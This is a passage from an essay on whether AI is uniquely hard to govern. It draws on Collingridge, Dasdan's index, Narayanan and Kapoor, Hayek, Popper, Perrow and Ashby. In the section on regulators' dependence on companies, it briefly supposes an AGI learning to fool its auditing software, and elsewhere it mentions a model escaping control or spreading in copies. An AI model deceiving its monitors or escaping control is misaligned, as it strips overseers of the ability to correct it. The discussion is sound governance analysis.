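These errors make it hard to compare two recent models, but they matter less when comparing AI progress with legislation. On a trend that doubles every 207 days, a 35% cut in a model's horizon equals about four months of progress, which is short compared with the AI Act's 51 months. The gaps between fields matter more. If visual computer work improves at the same rate as software but starts with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, it is three to four years behind. An official who regulates clerical work may have years longer to prepare than one who deals with hacking.

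A law doesn't become 190 times worse because models can do tasks 190 times longer. A duty to report serious accidents is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one. Rules that name particular products or abilities go out of date much faster. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models and was quickly out of date when such models became popular, but legislators added those duties before it became law.

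### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that makes the speed of a transition matter more. When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, gives an example of each mistake. American stem-cell research fell behind after Christian lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001. Governments did little about social media for two decades and are now struggling to deal with the harm.

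The dilemma leaves a useful period between when a harm becomes visible and when reversing course becomes too hard. Its length depends on how fast people come to rely on a technology, as well as on how fast the technology improves. A hospital that tries an AI model for a year alongside its old procedure can still go back to using only the old one. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model), people can download copies that nobody can recall, and the period may end before anyone has found the problem.

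Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a different difficulty in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called some problems "wicked" because people can't agree on what the problem is, they never finish solving it, and every attempt changes the situation, so nobody can practice first. A chess problem is difficult but not wicked, because everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate.

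AI seems to fit this description. Someone who worries most about extinction may want to slow every frontier developer down, while someone who worries most about concentrated power may object that a slowdown would protect whichever company was already ahead. More testing would help Collingridge's official, who lacks information, but it wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement between these two people, because they could agree on every test result and still want different things.

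Rittel and Webber also wrote that planners have no right to be wrong, which is close to Russell's statement that no entity has the right to make a mistake with AGI. But they were writing about ordinary public policy, such as choosing where to build a freeway or changing what schools teach. AI governance can be a wicked problem without being harder than other wicked problems, let alone the hardest ever.

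### Four earlier problems

Comparing AI with particular cases is more informative. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and some of them are open to dispute.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone loss | Climate change | Biological weapons | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 26 years from first reactor to non-proliferation treaty | 13 years from scientific warning to treaty | Builds up over decades | Science advances over decades, sometimes in jumps | Task length doubles in about 3 to 7 months |
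| Actors | A few states | Few producers, many users | Almost everyone | States, laboratories, possibly small groups | Few frontier developers, many users |
| Dual use | Partly separable by type of nuclear material | Harmful gases had useful jobs, but substitutes existed | Fossil fuels run much of the economy | Much of the same research helps medicine | The same model serves both |
| Hidden thresholds | Physics well understood, escalation less so | The Antarctic ozone hole was a surprise | Uncertain tipping points | Small changes can make a germ much worse | Abilities may surface after release |
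| Checking compliance | Moderately good | Good | Fairly good for fossil fuels | Poor | Possible for large computing sites, poor for copies |
| Permanent errors | Nuclear war | Recovery takes decades | Some losses are permanent | Nobody can recall an escaped germ | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Dependence on those regulated | Low, since states build the weapons | Some, for knowledge of substitutes | Some, with strong independent science | Some, on laboratories | High |

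Most of the features in these rows aren't unique to AI. Biological weapons are the most similar case overall, because the research is useful, a dangerous result may surprise the people who produce it, and inspectors can miss a small laboratory. AI is easier to manage than climate change in one respect, because a government would have to deal with far fewer companies to restrain the training of frontier models than to restrain the burning of coal.

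Speed alone is not a very good guide to difficulty. Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying gases, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Climate change is slower, and the scientific consensus about it is fairly clear, yet governments have found it much harder to act. One likely reason is that refrigerator makers could switch to other gases, while whole economies had been built around fossil fuels. For AI, how much people would have to give up may matter as much as how quickly the models improve.

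Dasdan makes a good case that dual use is harder to manage in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations generally use low-enriched uranium and bombs need much higher enrichment, so inspectors can measure the difference. A model that finds security holes for a company's engineers can also find them for an attacker, and it has nothing like an enrichment level for inspectors to measure.

Dasdan goes too far when he lists AI development as unobservable. People can copy weights instantly and run them in private, but training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips. Dasdan himself suggests that controlling computing may be the most promising approach because it makes some checking possible. He expects this to work less well as developers learn to get the same ability from less hardware, but that does not make checking impossible now.

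Hidden thresholds are a problem partly because a single score can hide how much a model's reliability varies between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official who knew only that the model's time horizon was about two hours couldn't tell which group a dangerous task fell into.

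Compared with earlier transitions, AI looks worst in the last row of the table. Chesterman argues that frontier companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise that governance needs. States built their own nuclear weapons and could train their own inspectors, but independent testers need a frontier AI company's cooperation to test a model before its release. One METR evaluation also takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work, and in May 2026 METR still had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

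Some proposed remedies would make regulators depend on AI as well. The Millennium Project suggests building software into each AGI to audit it continuously in real time. One panel contributor said that such software would need careful review, and that an attacker might exploit a built-in off switch. A nuclear inspector's instrument can also be faulty, but an AGI, unlike uranium, might learn how to produce a wrong reading.

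### Dasdan's comparison with arms control

Dasdan has tried to quantify this kind of comparison. His argument that AI development is a social dilemma rests on five conditions, from the number of independent actors to the difficulty of enforcing an agreement. He rates how strongly each condition applies, with 10 for low, 100 for medium, 1,000 for high and 10,000 for extreme. He then multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root.

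AGI is rated high on two conditions and extreme on three, for a score of 3,981. Rivalry between nuclear powers, climate change and bank runs each score 1,000. AGI's score is therefore about four times as high, not "orders of magnitude" higher, as Dasdan describes it. Each one-level increase in a rating multiplies the score by about 1.6, so lowering three of AGI's ratings by one level each would give it the same score as rivalry between nuclear powers.

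There are other reasons to be careful with the scores. Bank runs score as high as nuclear rivalry, yet government deposit insurance removed ordinary depositors' reason to rush to the bank and largely stopped them from starting runs. A well-chosen rule may therefore still solve a problem with a high score. The index also counts the size of the possible disaster as part of the difficulty, although Dasdan says elsewhere that a bigger disaster mainly makes failure more harmful. He gives present-day AI a score of about 1,000, but his own ratings for it, four highs and one extreme, work out to nearly 1,600.

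The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a catastrophe would hit everyone. Without that assumption, a country that expects to win the race might prefer racing to an agreement, and there would be no outcome that everyone preferred. Dasdan acknowledges this problem and answers that an AI that escapes control would threaten the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that even a large lead may not last.

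An invented example shows how much work each answer does. Two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, they share it safely. If only one races, it wins the whole prize, and if both race, the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Any racing brings a probability *q* of a catastrophe that costs each country 1,000. The leader can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
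| Leader holds back | 50 | −1,000*q* |
| Leader races | 100 − 1,100*q* | 80 − 1,080*q* |

If *q* is below about 2.8%, the leader prefers a race to an agreement. If *q* is above about 4.5%, the leader would rather share the prize than race alone, so it would hold back if it were sure its rival was doing the same. Dasdan's trap, in which both countries want an agreement but each would break it, exists only between those two figures. The range would be wider if two racing countries were more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

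The exact percentages apply only to the example, but the same tension appears in Dasdan's argument. A large shared risk makes an agreement attractive to everyone and makes cheating on it less attractive. If leaders really believed racing was likely to kill them, good inspections might be enough.

His point about not knowing who will win is stronger than it first looks. If the leader in the example thought it had only a 50% chance of winning, any risk of catastrophe, even one short of extinction, would make an agreement better for it than a race.

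Leaders' beliefs about the risk matter at least as much as the true risk. A government that puts *q* at 1% will race, one that puts it at 10% would like to stop, and neither has a good way to prove its figure. Dasdan admits that his argument is weaker if leaders discount the danger. He thinks they would still waste money on duplicate research and bidding wars for staff, which would be a much more ordinary problem.

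Many AI harms aren't shared in this way. If automation puts people out of work in one country while the profits go to another, the profiting country has no selfish reason to stop. Dasdan's argument applies much better to loss of control over very advanced AI than to jobs, surveillance or military advantage.

He says what would prove him wrong, including a voluntary and verifiable pause of at least twelve months that the major developers joined. If a proposed pause failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might have failed either because racing was always the better choice or because nobody could check who was keeping the promise.

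### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

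In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow work of changing how people do their jobs. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to rearrange buildings and working routines around it. In hospitals, mistakes slow this change further. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a widely used tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that missed two-thirds of cases. Even a tool that works has to fit in with doctors, records and liability laws.

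They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Most executives in the 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported no effect yet on productivity or jobs at their firms. These figures fit the slow view fairly well, although self-reports can miss gradual changes, and a technology can have little effect on most firms for years before it has a large one.

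METR also gives some support to this view, despite the steep trend it reports. It warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because its test tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while most jobs involve other people and a lot of background knowledge. Its task times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well. Models also do noticeably worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when an automatic check does.

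If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe for most uses. A school or clinic that takes ten years to adopt AI gives its regulator ten years to see what goes wrong. The AI Act's 51 months would then look like a fairly normal time for making a law.

Slow adoption protects people much less when a single user can do great harm. A criminal with a very capable hacking model doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and that the best place to stop an attack is often downstream of the model, for example by filtering fraudulent emails. This is a reasonable answer for fraud, but less convincing for an attack that only has to succeed once. Slow adoption also doesn't describe AI companies well, since their staff report using the newest models heavily.

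In a September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean predictable and that AI may have large effects no one foresees. That November, they published a list of shared views with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive that soon. Much of the dispute over whether AI is uniquely hard to govern is therefore about what developers will build and when.

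Another objection to "hardest ever" is that people have faced this sort of problem before. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) compares AI with students dropping out of engineering degrees. Paz argues that students often drop out because of how the parts of a degree fit together, whereas universities usually look for students with risk factors such as poor grades. For example, a student who misses one required course can't take the next, and loses more time with each delay. A teachers' strike that only inconveniences some students can push others out for good. Paz thinks AI can likewise do harm when no single component is faulty.

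Paz says the similarity is formal and more than an analogy, because both systems have feedback, adaptation and the other features of a complex adaptive system. That may be true, but we can't infer from these features how hard either system is to manage, because systems that share them can differ widely in difficulty.

Paz's own list of differences is more useful here. Universities have detailed records of what happens to each student, while data on AI are scattered and often secret. A university can usually reverse a bad policy, and the harm stays limited. Companies may respond to a new rule continuously, while universities adjust their courses to students' behaviour once a semester. Nobody with a lot of money lobbies against keeping students enrolled. These differences match several of the reasons for thinking AI is hard to govern, so Paz ends up supporting the modest claim that regulators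 can borrow methods from elsewhere but shouldn't expect the work to be as easy.

### Where "hardest ever" holds

For most present uses of AI, the claim that this transition is harder to manage than earlier ones is rhetoric. Chesterman thinks it would go too far to say AI requires a complete overhaul of regulation. Most of what it changes already falls under somebody's jurisdiction. Some old laws need amending, such as maritime rules that define a ship as a "manned" vessel, but legislators do that routinely. Courts can apply human rights law to a biased program and product liability to an unsafe one, though they may do it badly or slowly, as they have with other products.

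The claim is much more plausible for the most capable general models. Their abilities change faster than those of any technology in the table, and governments depend more heavily on the companies for knowledge they need. Each of these problems makes the other worse. A regulator with ten years could hire engineers, build testing laboratories and learn from mistakes, but one with only a year will probably have to ask the developer what its model can do. If the model could also escape control or spread in copies, the regulator might be unable to correct a mistake.

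Whether the AI transition is the "hardest ever" depends on what someone counts as hard. A person who cares most about how many people have to cooperate would choose climate change. Someone else might choose nuclear weapons, because their owners have to avoid a catastrophic war every year, indefinitely. Nobody has a good way to weigh those difficulties against the speed of AI, so it is defensible to say, as the Millennium Project does, that this transition "could be" the hardest, but not that it is.

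With AGI, governments can also still attach conditions to a new frontier model before a company trains it, when nobody depends on that model yet. They never had this advantage with climate change, because by the time most of them took warming seriously, their citizens already relied on coal, oil and gas for heat, transport and work. The advantage shrinks if competition from rival developers makes it harder to wait, or if customers come to rely on each new release within weeks.

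## Is the system too complex for anyone to govern as a whole?

Some governments may attach conditions to a frontier model before training, but people have long doubted that anyone can choose such conditions well for a very complicated system. The best-known doubts come from writers on economics, social reform and machines, mostly in the mid-twentieth century. Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, argues similarly that nobody can easily predict or control the behaviour of so many connected parts, and she asks regulators for some humility.

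Her main examples of overconfidence, though, are piecemeal rules. She criticises European and American rules for dealing almost entirely with particular products and uses whose risks people already know, and ignoring the wider system. So complexity isn't necessarily a reason to govern piece by piece. It could be an argument against a single authority that controls how AI develops, joint analysis of the parts, or separate regulators who each see only their own field.

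### Knowledge that no central office has

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planners would always lack knowledge they needed. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Good decisions depend partly on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo.
2. Many different people hold this knowledge, it changes all the time, and much of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics.
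3. A central board therefore can't have all the knowledge it needs, and has to leave many decisions to people on the spot.

Hayek's alternative was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price goes up and people all over the world use less tin, though almost none of them need to know what happened.

The argument works well for everyday uses of AI. A radiographer might know that a scan-reading program makes mistakes when patients can't lie flat on one old machine. A world agency would probably never hear about this, so its rules for reading scans would be worse than the hospital's own.

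Hayek's argument works less well for the training of frontier models. He was answering Oskar Lange, an economist who had defended a form of market socialism, and they were arguing about how to run a whole economy. Hayek also conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge, although someone would still have to choose them well. Much of what a government needs to know about a frontier model is this kind of technical knowledge, such as how much computing its training used and what it did in safety tests. A handful of companies have that knowledge, and the government may struggle to get it, mostly because the companies don't share it.

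Prices don't solve the problem here either. The price of tin reflects how scarce it is because people who use tin have to pay for it. A developer whose new model slightly raises the risk of a disaster in another country doesn't usually pay for that risk. Taxes or compulsory insurance could put a price on some of the danger, but someone would have to estimate the danger first.

Frontier models may weaken the claim that nobody can gather local knowledge. When nurses, lawyers and engineers describe their problems to a chatbot, they give a few companies some of the knowledge that Hayek thought would stay with the person on the spot. This helps the companies more than it helps any regulator.

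Hayek thought people on the spot need enough outside information to fit their decisions in with everyone else's, and that prices provide it in a very compact form. But a hospital that buys an AI model can't learn from its price that a bank found a serious fault in the same model last week, so someone has to tell the hospital.

### Too many policies to compare

*The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) describes an official who has to make policy on inflation. To be completely thorough, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. He would then compare every possible policy, including strict central control of the economy and removing all public controls.

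Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that weighing every goal and policy option was practical only for very simple problems. In practice, officials choose a limited goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few familiar options. They predict the results mainly from experience with similar small steps. They expect only partial success, so they keep repeating the process.

The number of possible policy packages doubles with each yes-or-no decision about AI, so twenty decisions produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, packages. An official who spent one minute on each, working around the clock, would need about two years, and the list of decisions would be out of date by then. A computer could go through the packages faster, but it couldn't determine how much unemployment people should accept for a lower risk of catastrophe.

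The best reply is that an official can consider policies together without comparing every possible combination. Twenty policy decisions make only 190 pairs, and a small team could check all of them for serious conflicts. For example, one rule might require companies to publish their safety research while another forbids them to publish anything that helps attackers. The team would miss effects that appear only when three or more policies combine, but it would find conflicts that twenty separate offices, each looking at its own rule, would probably overlook.

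Small steps have their own problems. Officials can't predict much from past experience if a new model does something no earlier model could. A small change in the law can also have a large effect. Paz argues that this is common in complex systems, and that later small adjustments cannot undo some choices. Letting one company publish a model's weights is one of those choices, though it may look like a minor exception.

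Lindblom allowed exceptions to his own method. *Skilled Muddling* (2024) quotes a 1979 article in which he wrote that doing better on complex problems usually means taking small steps more skilfully and abandoning them "only rarely". Someone can agree with that and still think extremely capable AI is one of the rare cases.

### Learning from large reforms

The philosopher Karl Popper was more concerned with what happens after a government acts. His argument, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), goes like this:

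1. Every large reform has effects that its planners didn't expect.
2. Planners find their mistakes by comparing what they expected with what happened.
3. If they change a great many things at once, they can't tell which change caused which effect.
4. A plan to remake a whole society therefore can't be corrected properly, whereas a small reform can.

He also argued that leaders who have fully committed themselves to a grand plan tend to silence complaints about it, so they don't learn when something is wrong.

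Suppose a government introduces licences for AI developers, new liability rules for hospitals and a tax on chips on the same day. Over the following year, reported accidents fall by a fifth. Any of the three measures could be responsible. Reports could also have fallen because the newest models are more reliable, or because the liability rules frightened hospitals into reporting less.

If every country adopts the same rule on the same day, its effects are harder to judge because there is no country without the rule for comparison. A world authority could introduce its rules in stages, but it would have to care more about finding its mistakes than about looking consistent.

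However, a large reform doesn't have to change many things. Requiring every developer in the world to report serious accidents is a single change, and officials could study its effects fairly easily. Piecemeal governance can also produce the confusion that Popper feared. If thirty regulators revise their rules in a year when companies release several new models, it will be hard to tell what worked. To find out, someone has to track what all thirty did, which is a form of joint analysis.

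Limits on AI also may not be the kind of plan Popper was attacking. He mainly opposed blueprints for an entire society, such as the one he found in Plato. He approved of plans for single institutions, including health insurance and courts, and thought reformers should fight the most urgent evils instead of aiming for an ideal state. A ban on training models beyond a certain ability until better safety tests exist would fit this approach fairly well, because it is aimed at a particular danger and leaves schools, courts and most companies alone.

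However, general AI could make the comparison with a blueprint more accurate. If AI could do most intellectual work, an authority that decided who may use it, which jobs it may do and who receives the profits would be deciding much of how society works. Popper's objection would then apply almost in full. How a government enforces a limit also matters. Inspecting a modest number of very large data centres is a limited task, while monitoring every home computer would require the kind of power he thought would destroy criticism.

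### When the first mistake can't be undone

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Popper defended small reforms partly because a failed one does limited damage that is fairly easy to repair. That isn't true of every step in AI, even among those that look small.

Suppose each release of a more capable model carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster. The chance that the disaster has happened is 50% after 69 releases and 63% after 100. But if developers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next one, the total risk never reaches 2%, however many models they release.

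Much therefore depends on whether people can learn from small failures how to avoid a large one. In aviation they often can, because a near miss can involve the same faulty part or misunderstanding as a crash. They may learn less from small failures in AI. If a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of general capability, a hundred safe releases below that level are poor evidence that the first release above it will be safe.

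Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish two ways a cow regulates its blood temperature. When the blood cools, the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. The skin also senses cold air, which lets the body respond before the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of response *error-controlled*, because it can't begin until something has gone wrong. They consider it a primitive method that can never be completely successful.

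Popper's trial and error is error-controlled in this sense. To prevent a permanent disaster, a government would need an early warning like the one a cow gets from its skin. For example, it could test models for dangerous abilities before their release and act on the results without waiting for an accident. This is a strong argument against relying on trial and error alone, but the warning has to be accurate. The connection between cold air and cold blood was tested over a very long period of evolution, while the connection between a test score and a catastrophe is partly guesswork.

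The risk of permanent mistakes is also a reason to be careful about founding a powerful authority. A world agency that could shut down any lab might be very hard to abolish, and its leaders might abuse their power. A temporary limit on training is easier to reverse, although a delay also does permanent harm if people die of diseases that faster AI research would have cured. The case for acting before the first error is therefore much stronger for limits that governments can remove than for permanent powers.

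### Safety measures that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in certain technologies. These technologies have many parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, so their operators may not understand what is going wrong. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Safety devices don't necessarily help, because each adds parts that can fail. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a nuclear reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

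A British power cut in August 2019 shows how a problem can get worse when it spreads from one system to another. Judge and Elahi report in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* that a lightning strike led the electricity network to disconnect over a million customers for about 45 minutes. Most other services recovered quickly, but the cut tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, and half of them couldn't restart until a technician arrived. Train companies cancelled 371 services and evacuated 23 trains. The electricity network's technical response worked as intended, so inspecting that network alone would not have revealed the problem with the trains.

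Some proposals for governing AI could make this kind of failure more likely. One example is the Millennium Project's idea of software that continuously audits every AGI. If that software could also halt any AGI, one bug in it might stop hospitals, banks and power stations at the same time.

Perrow also argued that a tightly coupled system needs central command, because there is no time to discuss what to do, but that if its parts can interact unexpectedly, it also needs people on the spot who are free to use their own judgement. It is very difficult for one organisation to provide both. Separate regulators have this problem too, since they may have plenty of local judgement but no way to act together within minutes.

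Some controls, though, reduce complexity by removing connections. Examples include a rule that keeps trading agents away from the software that runs water pumps, and a waiting period before a newly released model can operate in a power station. Such controls make a system easier to understand and give people more time to respond when something fails.

Perrow's recommendations were far from piecemeal. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, and accept and improve the rest, including chemical plants and airlines. Deciding not to build a reactor doesn't add parts to it, as safeguards can. His argument likewise weakens a plan to manage dangerous AI with elaborate safeguards much more than a plan not to build it.

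### How many responses does a regulator need?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication), gave the complexity objection a mathematical form. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes regulation as a game. A disturbance happens, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table shows the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response.

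His result, the *law of requisite variety*, requires that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses. Each response can produce the outcome "no harm" for at most one disturbance, so the 10 responses together can produce it for at most 10. The same is true of every other outcome, so the 1,000 disturbances must lead to at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 different outcomes, however clever the regulator is.

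In general, with *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* responses,

number of different outcomes ≥ *D* ÷ *R*.

To hold an outcome at a single value, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The objection to governing AI as a whole follows from this principle. AI can cause an enormous variety of problems, but any single authority has a limited number of responses, so it will fail to control most of what happens.

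Ashby applies similar reasoning to information. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions and needs a million bits a day to follow the movements of each (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he needs. An AI regulator who depends on a few dozen reports from companies could also receive far less information than they need.

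The condition often fails in practice. Blocking a criminal's access to a model may have the same result whether the criminal was after money or passwords. If each response gives the same outcome for 20 different disturbances, the minimum in the example drops from 100 outcomes to 5. If each gives the same outcome for 100 disturbances, the minimum is 1, and the law no longer rules out complete control. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that the popular version of the law, in which a regulator always needs as much variety as its disturbances, is not true in general. It gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, but still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

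The regulator's goal matters even more. Ashby judged a regulator by whether outcomes stayed within an acceptable set, which can be very large. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 disturbances would end in catastrophe if the regulator did nothing, and that cutting the power to a data centre would prevent it in all 30 cases. The regulator then needs only two responses, cutting the power and doing nothing. There will still be at least 500 different outcomes, as the law requires, and many may be unpleasant, but none will be the catastrophe. Even if each of the 30 dangerous disturbances needed its own response, 31 responses would be enough, compared with at least 1,000 to fix the outcome exactly.

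The general's task would shrink in the same way if all he had to know was whether the enemy had reached one particular bridge.

Preventing an AI catastrophe may still be hard. The regulator has to recognise the 30 dangerous cases in time, which may be the hardest part, and there has to be a response that works. Cutting the power, for example, doesn't stop a model that has already been copied elsewhere. Ashby's table also stays fixed during the game, whereas a developer that knows inspectors watch large data centres may spread its training across many small ones. Ashby's law gives only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, and one with far more can still fail.

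The law also doesn't show that many regulators are better than one. Suppose the 1,000 disturbances are combinations of ten possible problems in each of three fields, and each field has a regulator with ten responses. The three regulators have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combined responses. A world agency that applied one of ten standard rules to all three fields would have only ten responses. But if the agency let its three departments respond separately, it would also have 1,000. The law counts against uniform rules, which a single authority may be tempted to use but doesn't have to.

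Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", and added that the future would have to test this. This is a useful reminder that a ruler's own attention is limited, but it leaves out what he could do through subordinates. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) suggests that applying the law to institutions and nations is arguably more art than science, and much does depend on what someone decides to count as a response.

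### Does a regulator need a model of the whole system?

According to the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, a regulator can be good only if it is a model of whatever it regulates. This seems to offer another way to show that nobody can govern AI as a whole, because if nobody can model the AI transition, then nobody can regulate it well. Supporters of whole-system governance could instead cite the title as proof that regulators have to study the whole. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on both Conant and Ashby's theorem and the law of requisite variety to discuss whether people can control AI.

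The proof supports neither use. Conant and Ashby define success as making the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measure unpredictability with *entropy*, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They then reason in three steps:

1. Suppose that, in some state of the system, a regulator chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes. It could shift the odds in a way that made the overall outcome more predictable, so it wasn't the best possible regulator.
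2. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can drop all but one of them.
3. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

Predictable outcomes aren't necessarily good ones. If a fire brigade saves nine houses out of ten, the entropy of its outcomes is about 0.47 bits. If it let every house burn down, the entropy would be zero, so it would count as more successful if success were measured by low entropy.

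The theorem's definition of "model" is also very broad. A rule of doing nothing, whatever happens, assigns a response to every state, so it can qualify. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition applies even to systems that use no internal model, and concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that such models are necessary. Conant and Ashby themselves admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they describe these as unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world, including that the frequencies of different events stay constant or change slowly, which is hard to assume about AI.

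Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by changing what it claims. They define regulation as staying within a "good set" of states, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can interpret anything that does this as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. The new theorem is better, but a government can't use it to work out how much it needs to understand about AI before acting.

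How much regulators need to understand about what they regulate depends on the task. To keep employment steady while AI spreads, they need a fairly detailed model of the economy. Stopping an AI model from leaving a data centre requires knowing a lot about the data centre and much less about employment.

### Which plans the objections rule out

This table gives a rough judgement of how much each objection damages the two main parts of the whole-system view.

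| Objection | Against a single controlling authority | Against joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered knowledge (Hayek) | Strong for everyday uses, weak for frontier training | Moderate, because summaries lose local detail |
| Too many policies (Lindblom) | Strong against a complete plan | Strong against comparing everything, weak against checking the main links |
| Uncorrectable plans (Popper) | Strong if the authority changes many things at once or can't be removed | Weak |
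| Accidents caused by controls (Perrow) | Strong against elaborate safeguards, weak against not building | Weak, though some surprises will remain |
| Too few responses (Ashby) | Strong against uniform rules for everything, weak against preventing one kind of disaster | Very weak, because analysts don't have to respond |
| Need for a model (Conant and Ashby) | Weak | Weak, and no proof that analysis is necessary |

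Lindblom's objection is the only one that seriously weakens the case for joint analysis, and it rules out only the most ambitious kind. Nobody can work out every effect of every AI policy. It is much more modest to look for the strongest connections, ask people close to events what they are seeing, and expect to miss things, and none of these writers gives a good reason not to. Judge and Elahi take a similar position on complex systems generally. They think regulators have to give up the idea of controlling such systems, but also can't deal with complexity in separate silos.

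The objections are much stronger against a single authority whose job is to steer AI throughout the economy than against one whose job is only to prevent one or two specific disasters, which takes less local knowledge and fewer responses. But keeping the job that small is difficult. An agency that starts by preventing engineered pandemics may later need to know who is using which model, then who is buying laboratory equipment, and eventually what biologists are working on. Each extension could be reasonable, but each would also bring the agency closer to the kind of authority Hayek and Popper warned about.

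## How can a system be governed when it cannot be predicted?

Many people who describe AI as a complex adaptive system want governments to do more about it. They mostly advise officials to stop relying on long-term forecasts, watch AI closely, prepare to act quickly and change rules that don't work. Judge and Elahi call this navigating complexity. Whether the advice works depends on what officials watch, how soon they act and what they can do.

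### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale, and to keep adjusting their rules and institutions. They also want officials to accept weaker evidence when a risk could spread quickly through connected systems.

In an epidemic, the case for a strict measure can get weaker as evidence comes in. Closing the border when a country has ten cases might keep a disease out, but nobody knows yet how deadly it is. By the time doctors know, thousands of people may have it, and closing the border achieves much less. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argued in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (2021) that legal ideas such as proportionality and the required level of evidence fit a fast-growing epidemic badly because they assume a stable situation.

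In AI, early evidence might come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Kolt and colleagues think regulators may need to tighten safety standards when interim results point to a dangerous ability, without waiting for final results or a study of exactly how likely the harm is.

This is a form of the precautionary principle, which supports acting before anyone has proved that something is harmful. Critics object that it ignores the benefits people give up. Kolt and colleagues reply that the burdens of acting early often add up, while the harm from delay often multiplies. For example, a safeguard that costs 1 unit a month has cost 12 after one year and 24 after two. A harm that starts at 1 and doubles every four months has reached 8 after one year and 64 after two. If the safeguard prevents that harm, it looks like a waste of money after one year but well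 worth its cost after two.

The reply works only if the harm keeps doubling and the losses caused by the safeguard don't. Most growth eventually slows. The losses from a safeguard can also compound, for instance if it delays research that many later studies would have built on. Kolt and colleagues accept that their argument covers only certain cases, and they leave the thresholds to future work.

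### How early is early enough?

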